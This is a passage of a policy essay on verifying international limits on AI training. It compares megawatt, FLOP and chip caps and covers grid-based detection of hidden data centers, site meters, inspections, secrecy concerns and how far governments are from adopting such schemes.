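A megawatt limit is the easiest to check, but only if it applies to every data center. A 100 MW limit on all sites would also restrict cloud storage, video streaming and scientific computing. To exempt them, the agreement would have to define an AI data center, and inspectors would have to go inside to see whether a site was one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that accounting for electricity would intrude further into a country's affairs than counting computing would, because electricity has so many uses.

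A FLOP limit puts the least burden on other work and applies directly to the quantity most proposals want to control, but it is the hardest to check from outside. It also needs revision as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when their treaty takes effect to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than one trained with that amount today, which is partly why they chose a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much compute as that limit allows.

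Inspectors can check a limit on chips by counting them, without seeing anyone's code, and new chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues' draft would let a group of 16 H100s stay outside the monitored sites. Running in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, that group would take about three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the size at which the draft requires approval and monitoring. It would take almost six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which training is prohibited. The exemption would therefore allow some training that the draft is supposed to monitor, but almost none that it prohibits.

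All three kinds of limit give developers a reason to stay just below them. A developer could avoid a megawatt limit on each site by splitting its computing between sites, as it can under the American 50 MW rules. A national total would close this loophole, but inspectors would have to know about every site in the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a safety margin for a related problem, in which someone combines a small violation at a known site with another at a hidden one. In each place, inspectors could look for half the amount of computing that the agreement allows.

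A power threshold would work better as a trigger for inspection than as the limit on training. An agreement could cap training in FLOP and require operators of all data centers above 10 MW to declare each site's owner, chips and main use. Operators of conventional data centers would have to fill in a form and perhaps host one inspection, but could then continue their work. The agreement would require power meters only at sites where inspectors found large numbers of AI chips.

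### A fixed 100 MW limit after three years

Suppose two countries sign an agreement limiting each AI site to 100 MW of facility power. Developers fill such sites with GB200 processors on the day they sign. Computing per watt then improves by 26% to 40% a year, and the owners replace all their chips after three years.

| | On signing | After three years, at 26% a year | After three years, at 40% a year |
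|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per site | 88,000 | 177,000 | 243,000 |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 37 days | 18 days | 13 days |
| FLOP in a 100-day run | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Limit that would keep computing constant | 100 MW | 50 MW | 36 MW |

The calculation uses 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization. After three years, the same power limit permits 2 to 2.7 times as much training, although every meter reading is still within the limit. A developer could gain even more by training for longer. When the agreement is signed, a year-long run at one site would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP, the strict limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Three years later, a run of the same length would exceed that limit.

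A schedule for lowering the limit would have to assume how fast chips will improve. If they improved faster than the schedule assumed, the amount of computing allowed would still rise. If they improved more slowly, owners would have to switch off chips that were legal when they bought them, and would probably press their governments to leave the agreement. A yearly review based on the chips on sale would set the limit more accurately, but each review would be a new negotiation.

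### Finding an undeclared site in another country

Searching for data centers by their power use is manageable for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, made with 70% confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Construction since then must have raised the number, but analysts could still examine each site. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and a 0.1 MW load also looks like that of any of the millions of mid-sized commercial customers on the grid.

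Harack and colleagues suggest comparing a country's declared sites with its electrical infrastructure. In an invented example, analysts study a region of another country:

- **Power supply:** plants and transmission lines deliver an average of about 1,000 MW.
- **Declared data centers:** 300 MW.
- **Towns and known factories:** 500 MW.
- **Unexplained:** 1,000 − 300 − 500 = 200 MW.

If the combined error is 100 MW in either direction, the unexplained load is between 100 and 300 MW. That could power 55,000 to 165,000 H100s, or a metal smelter. A hidden 10 MW site would be too small to distinguish from the error. Analysts can use the subtraction to decide where to look, but they would still need images of cooling equipment, records of chip imports or a visit to identify the load.

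This method fails if the power never reaches the public grid. Wasil and colleagues point out that a country could put a data center inside a power plant, and Colossus 2 already runs without utility power. An outsider might notice a gas plant that burns a lot of fuel but sends little electricity to the surrounding area. That would require thermal images and the plant's fuel records, and the suspected government would hold some of those records.

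National electricity statistics are far too coarse to help find a hidden training cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million leading AI chips to an owning company, and that about 1.12 million of these are attributed to China. If each needed as much power as an H100, together they would use about 2 GW with cooling and other overhead, less than 0.2% of China's average load of roughly 1,200 GW. Even perfectly accurate national figures could not show whether those chips were in one secret cluster or spread among ordinary businesses.

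Verification therefore has to rely heavily on chip records and human sources. Customs officials can look for imports of AI chips that exceed what a region's declared sites need. Builders and equipment suppliers can reveal a project that can't be seen from above. Frontier training also involves many people who could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A government could try to use a small, closely watched team, and AI systems that automate engineering would make that easier.

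### From satellite images to inspections

The sequence below starts with methods that need no consent and ends with those that need the most. It combines elements of several proposals, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Layer | What the checking country does | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Images and chip records | Lists large sites and estimates their power | That there are no small or hidden sites |
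| Declarations | Receives each site's location, owner, chips, power and main use | That the declarations are true and complete |
| Grid comparison | Looks for large loads that no declaration explains | What those loads are |
| Meters | Records each declared site's energy and power pattern | How many FLOP a run used, and for which model |
| Inspections | Counts chips, traces power cables and checks seals | What the chips do between visits |
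| Re-running declared work | Repeats random parts of a job on trusted chips | That the operator declared every job |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Asks staff about undeclared work or sites | That nobody is lying |

Declarations come early because they give each later layer of verification a specific claim to test. Suppose a country declares a site with 20,000 GB200 processors that does only inference. The chips and their share of the other IT equipment need 44 MW, so the whole facility should need about 57 MW. A satellite image shows enough cooling for 100 MW, which alone proves little because owners install spare units. But the meter then records a steady 90 MW, about 33 MW more than the declared hardware should need.

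The extra 33 MW could power about 11,500 more GB200s. Poor cooling can't plausibly explain it, because the facility would have to use as much power for overhead as for computing. The site might have ordinary servers that the country didn't have to declare, so inspectors need to go in and count. If they find only the declared chips and a hall of storage equipment, the country has complied, although its declaration should have mentioned the hall. If they find more GB200s, they need the power pattern and the job records to determine whether those chips were training.

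Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to examine millions of chips repeatedly in detail. They propose that inspectors fully check each site once, then make smaller visits after repairs, at random, or when another country requests one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds visits during construction to prevent anyone from building a hidden room for undeclared chips. Meters could be installed during those visits, while the power cables are still easy to reach.

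The number of meters needed depends on how much error the parties will accept. A meter on each building's power supply would be cheap and would show the total load. A meter on each rack would show where unexplained power was going. Sensors on every AI chip would give the smallest error, but countries would have to manufacture and install millions of them.

A violator can choose which check to defeat, so the agreement is only about as reliable as its weakest essential part. Excellent meters at declared sites do not help detect an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the weakest part first as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

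The parties also need to agree in advance how to respond to an ambiguous result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation, then demanding more intrusive checks. If doubts remain, the other parties could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. In the example, the other parties would ask about the missing 33 MW well before making any accusation.

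### Secrecy and spying

The power grid is a military target, so governments have good reason to hide its details. A complete list of large loads would help an enemy choose what to bomb or hack. Harack and colleagues propose that a secure computer compare one country's declarations with the other's estimates and release only the result. They admit that the checking country could craft its estimates so that the results reveal where the major loads are, and that the country under inspection could learn how much foreign intelligence agencies already know.

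A simpler reply is that an agreement needs only the location and power of large AI sites, not a map of the grid. Companies already announce many of these sites, and satellites can photograph them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The hardest cases would be AI clusters inside military or intelligence facilities. Harack and colleagues advise countries to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible, which is much easier before construction than afterwards.

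Another concern about meters is that detailed power readings can leak the data a chip is processing. Harack and colleagues report that this is possible with 1,000 readings a second from one chip, even when its security features are on. A site-level detector needs only two to four readings a second from thousands of chips combined, and Harack and colleagues consider stealing data this way infeasible with combined readings. The concern is more serious for probes on individual chips, which took far more than 1,000 readings a second in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

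Countries could reduce the risk by jointly designing a simple meter and publishing the design. The meters would not be connected to the internet, and each side would take apart a random sample to check that nothing had been added. Inspectors pose less of a problem, because someone who walks through a data center sees racks and cables but not the model. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet inspectors visited much more sensitive missile sites under a 1987 treaty. The parties would still have to limit surprise inspections, which a country could abuse to get into places that have nothing to do with AI.

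### Hidden sites and unreliable grid data

Critics of any AI treaty can argue that it would bind honest countries while others trained in secret. MIRI's summary warns that monitoring large sites gives cheaters a reason to spread a run across many smaller ones. Harack and colleagues design their schemes assuming that such distributed training will lose little efficiency. If that assumption is correct, a power threshold for inspections would have to fall well below 10 MW, to a level at which power data can't distinguish data centers from other buildings.

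The best reply is that a hidden cluster needs a supply of chips. If every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, a secret project can use only chips that already exist outside the system, and some of those will fail or become outdated. This is a strong reason to doubt that a secret project could keep pace with the frontier for many years, but the argument is weaker for the first years of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a site at the top of that range would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

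Power monitoring is particularly difficult in China because a foreign government can't require Chinese utilities to open their records or easily check what they provide. Epoch AI's database also includes few Chinese sites, so there is less outside evidence to compare with official figures. Any country that controlled its own grid data would present the same problem, and Chinese officials could object that American sites with private gas turbines are equally hard to track through utility records. An agreement would therefore have to avoid depending on either country's statistics. Jointly designed meters at declared sites, satellite images and a right to request inspections would give both sides evidence they had collected themselves.

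A longer-term objection is that better chips and algorithms will eventually put any fixed level of capability within reach of small groups. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts this and concludes that preventing violations indefinitely is probably unrealistic. Verification would cover the most advanced systems and give countries time to prepare defenses before others can build systems with similar capabilities. Power monitoring is better suited to this purpose than to enforcing a permanent ban, because it works best on the largest sites at any given time.

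### How close governments are to using any of this

Researchers proposed all of these designs, and none is a government's negotiating position. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that key figures in the United States and China had recognized global security risks from AI and shown interest in international governance. Such statements fall well short of a commitment to declare sites, exchange power data or accept foreign meters. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their proposed treaty did not exist.

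The equipment for verifying an agreement isn't ready. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but that about five years of serious effort could make it possible. Instead of starting with a treaty, two governments could run a small trial. Each could declare one civilian AI site, let the other install a jointly designed meter, and compare the readings with a known schedule of training and inference. The trial would produce site-level error rates, which no one has yet published, without limiting how much either country could train.
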